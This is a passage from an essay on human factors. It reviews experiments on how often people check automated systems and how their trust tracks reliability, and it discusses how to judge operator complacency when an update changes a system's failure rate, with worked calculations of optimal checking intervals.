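Detection rates are only indirect evidence of how often people checked, so Bagheri and Jamieson recorded eye movements 30 times a second. Their data are the most direct evidence here on checking. They divided 24 participants into four groups of six. Two groups used automation with constant reliability, high for one group and low for the other. The other two used automation whose reliability alternated, starting high for one group and low for the other.

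People with constantly good automation detected the fewest failures and went the longest between looks at the gauges. They steered and managed fuel no better than anyone else, so the time they saved on the gauges brought no measurable benefit. But people with constantly poor automation looked at the gauges about as often as the alternating groups and detected about as many failures, which contradicts the 1993 result. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that the procedures differed in some way the published description did not mention. With six people in a group, the contradiction could also be due to chance. Bagheri and Jamieson's result agrees with another 1993 experiment, by May and others, in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower.

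If the replication is right, the results for constantly poor automation are no longer puzzling and the rational explanation looks better, but one comparison still needs explaining. In blocks where the automation was highly reliable, everybody had two failures to find, yet people with alternating reliability found more of them than people whose automation was always good. This could be because they had just come from a bad block and were still looking often, but then coming from a good block should have made them do worse in bad blocks than people with constantly poor automation. They did slightly better in 11 of the 12 blocks, although the difference was not statistically significant. Experiencing changes in reliability may therefore have kept them looking often in both good and bad blocks.

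Eye movements also changed over time in a way that the detection rates did not show. In the group with constantly good automation, the interval between looks grew over the first three blocks. From the fourth block on, it shrank toward that of the other groups, although the reliability had not changed. This group also had the least confidence in their ability to monitor the gauges. They knew that the automation was imperfect but saw few failures, so they may have suspected that they were missing some.

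People who left longer intervals between looks tended to detect fewer failures (a correlation of −0.57), but this leaves about two-thirds of the variation in detection unexplained. A person can look often and still miss failures, or look rarely and happen to catch them. People who trusted the automation more also tended to leave longer intervals, though this correlation was weaker (0.34). Average trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups, but the experiment was too small to settle the question, with only about a 30% chance of detecting a difference.

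### What people believe about the failure rate

People have to notice that a system has become less reliable before they can respond by checking it more. In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), students classified ships on a map with the help of an automated adviser. For each ship, they gave their own answer, saw the adviser's, accepted or rejected it, and then learned the correct one. They then used a slider to estimate how likely the adviser was to be right about the next ship.

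In one experiment, the adviser's reliability switched between 95% and 55% after every 40 ships, while a comparison group had an adviser that was right 75% of the time throughout. In another, the adviser was right on 90% of the first 40 ships, on 70%, 50% or 30% of the next 40, and on 90% of the last 80. Nobody warned the students of these changes.

People's estimates of the adviser's reliability moved in the right direction but lagged behind the true reliability and did not fully catch up. The latest result had a large effect on these estimates. When the adviser became reliable again after a period of low reliability, people gave lower estimates than they had before that period.

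A simple formula called the *delta rule* describes this kind of learning. After each case, the person moves their estimate part of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong, and α, the learning rate, is between 0 and 1. If the old estimate is 90% and α is 0.1, an error lowers the estimate to 81% and a correct answer raises it to 91%. Each new outcome shrinks the influence of all earlier ones by a tenth, so the last seven outcomes together have slightly more than half the weight.

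Choosing α involves the same trade-off as choosing how many old checks to average. If the true reliability is steady at 75%, an estimate with α = 0.1 is typically off by about 10 percentage points, and one with α = 0.02 by about 4. But after the reliability changes, the estimate with α = 0.1 moves halfway to the new level in about 7 outcomes, while the one with α = 0.02 takes about 34.

In a two-speed version of the rule, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one. They normally use the slow estimate, but if the two differ by more than a certain amount, they assume something has changed and switch to the fast one. Suppose both estimates start at 90%, the learning rates are 0.05 for the slow one and 0.3 for the fast one, and the person switches when the estimates are more than 25 points apart.

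| Latest outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Estimate the person gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| error | 86% | 63% | 86% |
| error | 81% | 44% | 44% |
| correct | 82% | 61% | 82% |

The first error has little effect, the second causes a collapse, and one correct answer restores most of the loss. The slow estimate, however, still reflects the bad period. With a learning rate of 0.02, 45% of the original gap would remain after 40 more cases, which may explain why poor performance affected the students for so long.

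Strickland and others (2024) compared the two-speed rule with seven other models, using the judgements of 240 students from these experiments and an earlier one. They scored each model on how well it fitted a person's estimates, with a penalty for every extra adjustable number. The two-speed rule did best in seven of the eight experimental groups. It came second in the eighth, but would have come first without one student who answered unusually.

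One of the other models gives every past outcome the same weight, which is right for someone who believes that the failure rate is constant. If the adviser had been right for 90% of the first 40 ships and 30% of the next 40, this model would put its reliability at about 60%, twice the current figure. Among students whose answers clearly favoured one model, the equal-weight model was best for at most 9% in any group. Students gave recent outcomes extra weight even when the reliability stayed at 75% throughout. In that group, doing so only made their estimates less accurate, but they couldn't have known that the reliability would stay the same.

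Group averages hide large differences between people. The ordinary or the two-speed delta rule best described 26% to 61% of the clear cases, depending on the group. Other people kept their estimate until the evidence against it was strong, then jumped to a new one. A model with no learning best described 7% to 47% of the clear cases. This was most common in the group where reliability fell from 90% to 70% and then recovered, even though the failure rate had tripled for 40 ships in a row.

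The students received the correct answer for every ship, so in effect they checked everything without any effort. Their adviser also failed far more often than most working systems. At a failure rate of 1%, a session of 160 ships would contain only one or two errors, and the experiment doesn't show how people form estimates from so few. If they still followed a delta rule with α = 0.1, a single error would raise their estimate of the failure rate from 1% to almost 11%, and it would take 17 correct outputs in a row to bring it back below 2%. Someone with a 2% threshold for checking would therefore check everything for a while after an error and then stop, much like an inspector following Dodge's plan. But unlike the inspector, they would not continue to check a sample, so no later error could change their estimate.

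Underestimating a system that has recovered probably does less harm than being slow to notice a decline, because missed errors usually do more damage than unnecessary checks.

### Judging too soon

In Hutchinson and colleagues' experiments, people gave an estimate after every case, whether or not they felt ready to. Furuya, Battistel and colleagues (2024), in *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes*, let people decide when they had seen enough. Twenty students wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins, one object every four seconds. The robot put 25%, 50% or 75% of the objects in the right bin. Students pressed a button when they felt sure of the robot's reliability. After that, its reliability could rise or fall by 25 or 50 percentage points, or stay the same. Students pressed the button again when they noticed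 a change, and once more when they felt confident about the new level. Finally, they said whether the robot had got better or worse. At each of these steps, they could also answer that nothing had changed.

Each student did this 27 times, with ten more rounds at random reliability levels mixed in so that nobody could just learn the three levels. The robot looked, sounded and moved differently each time, to discourage students from applying what they had learned about the previous one. Furuya and colleagues found that people made up their minds before they had enough evidence for a confident judgement.

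Suppose the robot has improved from 50% to 75%, and an ideal observer wants odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the new level over the old one. The observer would need to see roughly 23 objects on average, by the earlier formula for detection delay, which takes about a minute and a half. A jump from 25% to 75% takes only five or six objects, or a little over 20 seconds. An observer who waits equally long in both cases will judge the smaller change too soon.

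The students could notice a change more easily because they had no other work, could see whether each object went into the right bin, and knew that a change could come only after they had pressed the button. Tan et al. describe a harder situation, which they call silent reliability degradation. The system gives no sign that its condition has changed, and operators have to infer the decline from a few scattered errors while carrying on with their work. A small change in a low failure rate is even harder to detect. As calculated earlier, detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 1,800 checks, and people are unlikely to keep an accurate count for that long if they tire of watching a robot after a minute.

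### Following advice and trusting it

People who judge a system's reliability accurately do not always use it accordingly. Hutchinson and colleagues found that students accepted more advice when they thought the adviser was more reliable than themselves, so a student with little confidence in their own answers might follow an adviser they considered mediocre. After a period of low reliability, students' estimates of the adviser's reliability also diverged from how often they accepted its advice. Employers therefore may not be able to tell how often staff follow a system just by asking how reliable they think it is.

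In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) had people decide which of two colours was more common in an image, with help from an automated aid. Over 300 images, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust fell in both groups, even though the aid became more reliable for one of them. People's accuracy still rose and fell with the aid's reliability, which suggests that they kept using its advice. People with more confidence in their own ability adjusted their trust more as the reliability changed.

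Accuracy is a poor guide to whether people changed their behaviour, however. Suppose that a person working alone is right on a share a of the images and the aid on a share r. Whenever the two disagree, the person switches to the aid's answer with a fixed probability s. Because there are only two possible answers, the person's final accuracy is

(1 − s)a + sr

If a is 65% and s is 50%, the person's accuracy rises from 57.5% to 82.5% as the aid's accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, even though the person treats the aid the same way throughout. An experimenter therefore has to measure s to find out whether the person relies on the aid more.

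Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, did this with a similar task. People chose between blue and orange, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted how often people switched answers when the aid disagreed with them, and asked about trust after every ten images. They analysed data from 80 people, 40 in each group.

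Switching became more common as the aid improved and less common as it got worse. The two trends clearly differed, but each was small, and neither was statistically significant by itself. Switching rose by an estimated 10 percentage points or so in the group whose aid improved and fell by about 15 in the group whose aid got worse, while the aid's reliability changed by 50 points, between chance and perfect accuracy. Ratings of trust did not change significantly in either group.

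The participants never learned which answers were correct, which might explain the weak response. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, therefore repeated the design with another 80 people and showed them the correct answer after every image. The researchers expected trust to rise and fall with reliability this time, but it did not. People who started with a perfect aid trusted it more than the other group did throughout, even when it had become no better than guessing. Their accuracy also depended more strongly on the aid's reliability. In the formula above, this dependence is the slope s, and a steeper slope suggests that they followed the aid more often.

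Holland and Neyedli suggest that a good start makes people less critical later. This is plausible, but their experiment inferred reliance from accuracy and did not measure how closely people examined each recommendation. Trust also does not always stay so flat. Furuya and colleagues cite research in which trust in robots changed with their reliability, and other work in which bad experiences lowered trust more than good ones raised it. The colour tasks had low stakes and used online participants who were paid a few dollars. Even so, a company that surveys its staff's trust in a system after an update shouldn't assume the answers show how carefully they check.

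### After an update

In most of these experiments, only the frequency of errors changed. Bansal and colleagues tested what happens when an update changes which cases an AI gets wrong. They had online workers play a game in which an AI assistant judged whether objects were defective. Players could accept the assistant's answer or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one lost 16 cents.

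Choosing "compute" counts as a check. Its cost, c, is the 4 cents that accepting a correct answer would have earned. Accepting a wrong answer loses 16 cents instead of earning 4, so the loss from an error, L, is 20 cents. By the rule pL > c, a player should check when the chance of an error is above 20%. Marvin was wrong exactly 20% of the time at first, so accepting everything and checking everything both earned nothing on average. Players could make money only by learning where Marvin failed. The errors depended on visible features of the objects. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else.

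The game lasted 150 rounds. After round 75, some players received an update that raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For another, it also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously judged correctly. Only the first update was fully compatible by the score described earlier. Players with the first update earned more than players with no update. Players with the second earned less than those with no update, even though their Marvin was more accurate.

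The payments help explain this result. A player who knows all of Marvin's weak spots earns an average of 3.2 cents per round before the update and could earn 3.4 after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, that improvement is worth at most 15 cents, which is less than the 16 cents that accepting a single wrong answer costs. In the worst case, all the new errors fall on objects that the player has learned to accept, and average earnings drop to 0.2 cents per round if the player keeps the old habits. With an update that only removes errors, the same habits still earn 3.2 cents, so learning slowly loses the player nothing. Different payments would change the size of the effect, and smaller penalties for errors would make the better accuracy more likely to pay off.

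Bansal and colleagues don't report how often players chose to check, but players' earnings suggest how they adapted. Earnings rose while players learned Marvin's weak spots, dropped after a disruptive update, then recovered and levelled off as players learned the new ones. The recovery depended on players finding out after every round whether the answer was right, even when they had accepted it without checking.

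Outside the laboratory, the best way to measure checking would be to record what people do. Software that reads invoices could log whether a reviewer opened the original document before approving an entry, and a firm could compare the weeks before and after an update. The firm would have to account for changes in the mix of invoices, and for staff who check more only because they have heard about the update. Complaints are a poor substitute for such a record. When the quality of Claude Code fell in the spring of 2026, many users noticed, but their complaints do not show how much of its work they had been checking, or how many other users noticed nothing.

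An office worker who accepts an output usually isn't told whether it was right. Suppose a player in Marvin's game learned the truth only by choosing "compute", and had got used to checking blue squares and accepting everything else. After the worst kind of update, Marvin would be right every time the player checked a blue square. The player would conclude that Marvin had become perfect, even though 19% of the answers they accepted were wrong. If they checked ten randomly chosen objects from the accepted group, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of the new errors.

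## Can an operator be called complacent when the right rate keeps moving?

None of that player's checks had found a failure, which is also what a player would expect from an assistant that had improved. Someone who saw only the player's losses, and not the results of these checks, might call the player complacent.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000, and Moray again in 2003, that missing a failure does not prove an operator was complacent. According to Bagheri and Jamieson's account of the argument, even someone who behaves optimally can miss signals, so evidence of complacency has to show that the person looked too rarely. Moray's 2003 paper distinguishes complacent operators, who check less often than the optimal rate, from eutactic operators, who check at that rate, and sceptical operators, who check more often.

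A late discovery is weak evidence of complacency. In the earlier example with persistent faults, the operator should check every 10 hours. An operator who does so takes five hours on average to find a fault, but one fault in ten runs for more than nine hours. Anyone who investigated only such a fault could not tell this operator from a careless one. A careless operator can also be lucky, since someone who checks every 100 hours still finds one fault in ten within ten hours. With isolated errors, the eutactic operator may even miss every error, because below the threshold the best policy is not to check at all.

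Moray and Inagaki also thought it unfair to call operators complacent, because the word blames them for behaviour that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design", in a passage quoted in *Complacency* by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. Aerossurance also reports that British rail accident investigators looked at accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005 and classed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them. It warns that this may have been a convenient label. When the investigators analysed the near misses of 2015, they found that in more than half, conditions on site had changed from those in the safety plan. Such changes can put a team in danger even if it follows a plan that was safe when written.

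Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), agreed that complacency has to mean checking less than some standard requires, but objected that the optimal checking rate is hard to calculate outside the laboratory. An experimenter sets the failure rate and knows the consequences of a miss, whereas a control-room manager has to guess both. The manager also has to put a value on the work that competes with monitoring, since their review found complacency where people had several tasks at once. Even a manager who got all these numbers right would have to recalculate when the failure rate changed.

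### The same behaviour before and after an update

Suppose the developer replaces the system's software overnight without telling anyone, and the failure rate rises from 0.001 to 0.1 per hour. The best checking interval falls from 10 hours to about 1. The operator, who has checked every 10 hours for a year, does the same the next day. By Moray's definition, the update has turned a eutactic operator into a complacent one, even though the operator's behavior hasn't changed.

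The operator can learn of the change only from the checks. After 10 hours of running, a check finds a fault 1% of the time at the old rate and 63% of the time at the new one. Suppose the operator always allows a 1% chance that such a change has happened. One fault then raises the chance to 39%, and another at the next check raises it to 98%. The operator finds the second fault after 32 hours on average, a delay that loses nearly three hours of work compared with hourly checks from the start.

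Whether the operator did anything wrong in those 32 hours depends on the standard. The table gives the checking interval, in hours, that each of three standards would require.

| Standard | Before the update | After the update, with no fault found yet | After the first fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true current failure rate | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| The best estimate from the evidence | 8 | 8 | 1.7 |
| A tolerable cost at any rate from 0.001 to 0.1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

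If we judge the operator by the true rate, they are at fault from the first hour after the update, as is everyone else who uses the system and doesn't happen to check it hourly. Someone who had wasted time on hourly checks for years would suddenly be exemplary. An operator who heard about an update and ignored it would be blameless if it turned out to be harmless. The true rate is the right basis for calculating the losses from a poor schedule, but using it to judge people makes the judgment depend on facts that nobody at the site could have known.

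The best-estimate standard is fairer. The 1% chance of a bad change justifies checking every 8 hours instead of every 10, but staying at 10 raises the expected cost by only about 2%, which is hardly enough to call an operator complacent. The first fault is still more likely to be bad luck, but it leaves a 39% chance of the higher rate, which shortens the best interval to 1.7 hours. An operator who repairs the fault and then waits another 10 hours is therefore checking too rarely on the evidence available.

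Sometimes this standard gives a clear answer without a precise rate. In May 2015, track workers near Doncaster walked back from a job while trains were running, and nothing happened. After lunch they walked along the line again without having it closed, and had a near miss. The team agreed that complacency had played a part. One safe walk is almost no evidence of safety, because by the calculation behind the rule of three it excludes only failure rates above 95%. The workers knew about the trains and could have asked for the line to be closed.

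However, a best estimate depends on evidence the operator has to collect. Someone who checks monthly will see fewer signs of trouble than someone who checks daily, and so will have a better excuse for carrying on. The officers of the Royal Majesty could have said that every hourly plot agreed with the GPS, although the Loran receiver in the same room would have shown them the error. So the standard must include what an operator could have found out with reasonable checking, and someone has to decide how much checking is reasonable before anything looks wrong. Honest people may also disagree about the initial chance of a bad change. If that chance is 10% instead of 1%, the best interval before any fault is 3.3 hours instead of 8.

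A firm can settle both questions in advance by choosing an interval that works tolerably over a range of failure rates. For rates between 0.001 and 0.1, the geometric middle is 0.01, and the best interval for that rate is 3.2 hours. The total time lost is then never more than 74% above the minimum for the true rate. With the ten-hour interval, it is nearly four times the minimum at the top of the range. By this standard, the ten-hour interval was already too long before the update, and whoever set it, often a manager, is responsible. In a year when the failure rate doesn't change, however, the shorter interval takes about 22 hours more in total than the ten-hour one.

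The weak point is the choice of range. If it extends to one fault per hour, the checking interval shrinks to 1.8 hours. After an accident, an investigator can always choose a range wide enough to include what happened, so the firm should write down its range beforehand. Then an operator who keeps to the agreed minimum and checks more often after a fault or a warning has done what anyone could reasonably ask.

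### Counting the evidence people looked at

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) assessed complacency without calculating an optimal checking rate. In their experiment, people ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Confirming a diagnosis required a particular set of readings. The researchers recorded how many of these readings people looked at before accepting the aid's advice, and counted anything less than the full set as complacency. Many participants skipped some readings, but those who had experienced rare failures of the aid in training skipped fewer.

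This measure records what people did, so luck in catching failures doesn't affect it, and an unannounced update cannot cause a careful person to be classed as complacent. It works well where the rules of a job require full verification every time. In other jobs, using it means assuming that full verification is worth the effort, which depends on the failure rate.

Suppose fully checking a diagnosis takes four 15-second readings, and acting on a wrong diagnosis wastes 50 minutes. The first two readings expose 80% of wrong diagnoses, and the other two expose the rest. The first pair is worthwhile if more than 1.25% of diagnoses are wrong, but the second pair is worthwhile only if more than about 5% are. At 3%, stopping after the first pair is the best policy, but a person who does so would be complacent according to the count. If an update raises the failure rate to 10%, stopping there becomes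 a mistake.

A related experiment shows that people may check one part of a system well and another badly. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 people on a system that both raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced missed alarms later checked more carefully for problems that had set off no alarm, and overlooked fewer of them. But they verified the diagnoses no better than the others did, and were just as likely to follow a wrong one. This is partly defensible, because a missed alarm may be poor evidence about the quality of the diagnoses, but it suggests that experience with one kind of failure may not prepare an operator for another.

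### An optimum that ignores the failure rate

If the optimal checking rate were the same at every failure rate, a change in reliability could not turn a eutactic operator into a complacent one. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reports that the optimal rate did not vary with the failure rate in the simulated flight task, in which people steered, managed fuel and watched four automated gauges.

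In the model, each look takes one second, so a person can divide at most one look per second among the three displays. Each display has a penalty that falls from 1, if the person never looks at it, to 0, if the person looks every second. The penalty is the share of automation failures missed for the gauges, and the share of time outside the target limits for steering and fuel. Bagheri and Jamieson estimated these curves by having people look at one display at a time to the beat of a metronome, and then found the division of looks with the lowest total penalty. The best plan was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds with the more reliable automation and every 4.4 seconds with the less reliable one.

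The main explanation is that misses are measured as a share of failures. The better automation left two failures in each ten-minute block and the worse one left seven, but missing all of them carries a penalty of 1 in both cases, so the number of failures never enters the optimisation. Bagheri and Jamieson chose this measure because they had told participants that the three tasks were equally important. The failures also came at random and disappeared after ten seconds, so a given looking rate caught about the same share at either level of reliability.

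Outside the experiment, a firm usually loses something for each missed failure, so it loses more from seven than from two. Suppose one look every ten seconds is just enough to catch every failure. This takes 60 seconds of looking per block, which is 30 seconds per failure caught with the good automation (two failures) and 8.6 with the poor one (seven failures). If a missed failure is as harmful as losing 20 seconds of attention, the person should watch the poor automation and ignore the good one. If it is as harmful as losing a full minute, the person should watch both. So the result holds only where even the lowest failure rate justifies full checking, as in the all-or-nothing rule for isolated errors.

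It doesn't hold for persistent faults. A stuck valve will not reset itself after ten seconds, and the loss grows with both the number of faults and how long they last. The square-root rule then applies, and the flight task does not help the ten-hour operator.

The model also includes nothing for people to look at besides the three displays. Checking the gauges hurts performance only by taking looks away from the other two displays, and there was enough time to do nearly perfectly on all three. Bagheri and Jamieson point out that a person who followed the optimal plan would catch almost all the malfunctions without automation, and they question why the task was automated at all. Employers usually automate a task because people don't have enough spare attention to do it themselves.

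Bagheri and Jamieson used the model's optimum as a reference for comparing strategies. They did not expect people to reach it, because participants also had to look at the keyboard. Three of the four groups divided their attention significantly worse than the optimum. All four tended to look too little at the steering display and too much at the fuel display, so by a strict reading of Moray's definition, they were complacent about their own steering.

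People with constantly good automation looked at the gauges less than was optimal at first, but later caught up with the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson took this recovery as evidence against complacency, which other researchers expect to develop during long use of reliable automation. Moray defines complacency differently, by comparing how much people look with the optimum. If the optimum is sound, these people were complacent by his definition at first and less so later.

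The optimum is a rough estimate. In the model, people look at regular intervals, although it would be sensible to watch the fuel more closely as it neared a limit. The data for the fuel curve came from only three people, and their results varied widely with the strategy they used.

### More careful operators or better-informed ones

Operators know failure rates can change, which is a reason to check more often than the latest figure suggests, as people often argue. But in the example, the 1% chance of a hundredfold increase justifies only shortening the interval between checks from 10 hours to 8, not checking hourly.

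Asking people who watch a display continuously to take more care may also have little effect. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, conclude from decades of research that vigilance declines quickly and reliably, often even in motivated people. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is impossible. If so, a lapse during a long watch is weak evidence of a bad attitude. An operator who skips a one-minute check due every eight hours has less of an excuse, because a timer can remind them.

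The developer can often solve the problem with much less effort. If a thousand customers run the system in the example, they lose about 2,900 hours in total to the unannounced update before they notice the higher failure rate, and one message could have prevented most of that loss. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that developers and vendors must invest in clear communication because safe operation depends on what users understand. Where failure rates can change between versions, this should include telling users when a version changes. A developer who knows of a change and doesn't tell users is more to blame for the missed faults than an operator who keeps to last month's schedule.

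A bare notice that something has changed is of limited use, however. Suppose an operator responds to each announcement by checking hourly for 30 hours. If the update did no harm, this wastes about 24 minutes. If it raised the failure rate to 0.1, this saves about 165 minutes. Checking hourly is worthwhile only if more than about one announced update in eight is that harmful. If only one in fifty is, the operator should instead shorten the interval to six or seven hours. If developers announce trivial changes in the same words as serious ones, their customers will reasonably learn to give the notices little attention. A useful notice lists the functions that changed, the tests the developer ran and the kinds of error that became more common, so that the operator knows where to look.

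Developers can't announce changes they don't know about. Anthropic, for example, could not warn users when it introduced the idle-session fault in its programming tool, because its tests had missed the fault. A duty to announce changes therefore has to come with a duty to look for them after release and to tell customers about a suspected decline before the cause is certain. For the ten-hour operator, even an unconfirmed warning that raised the chance of a bad change from 1% to 10% would cut the best checking interval from 8 hours to 3.3.
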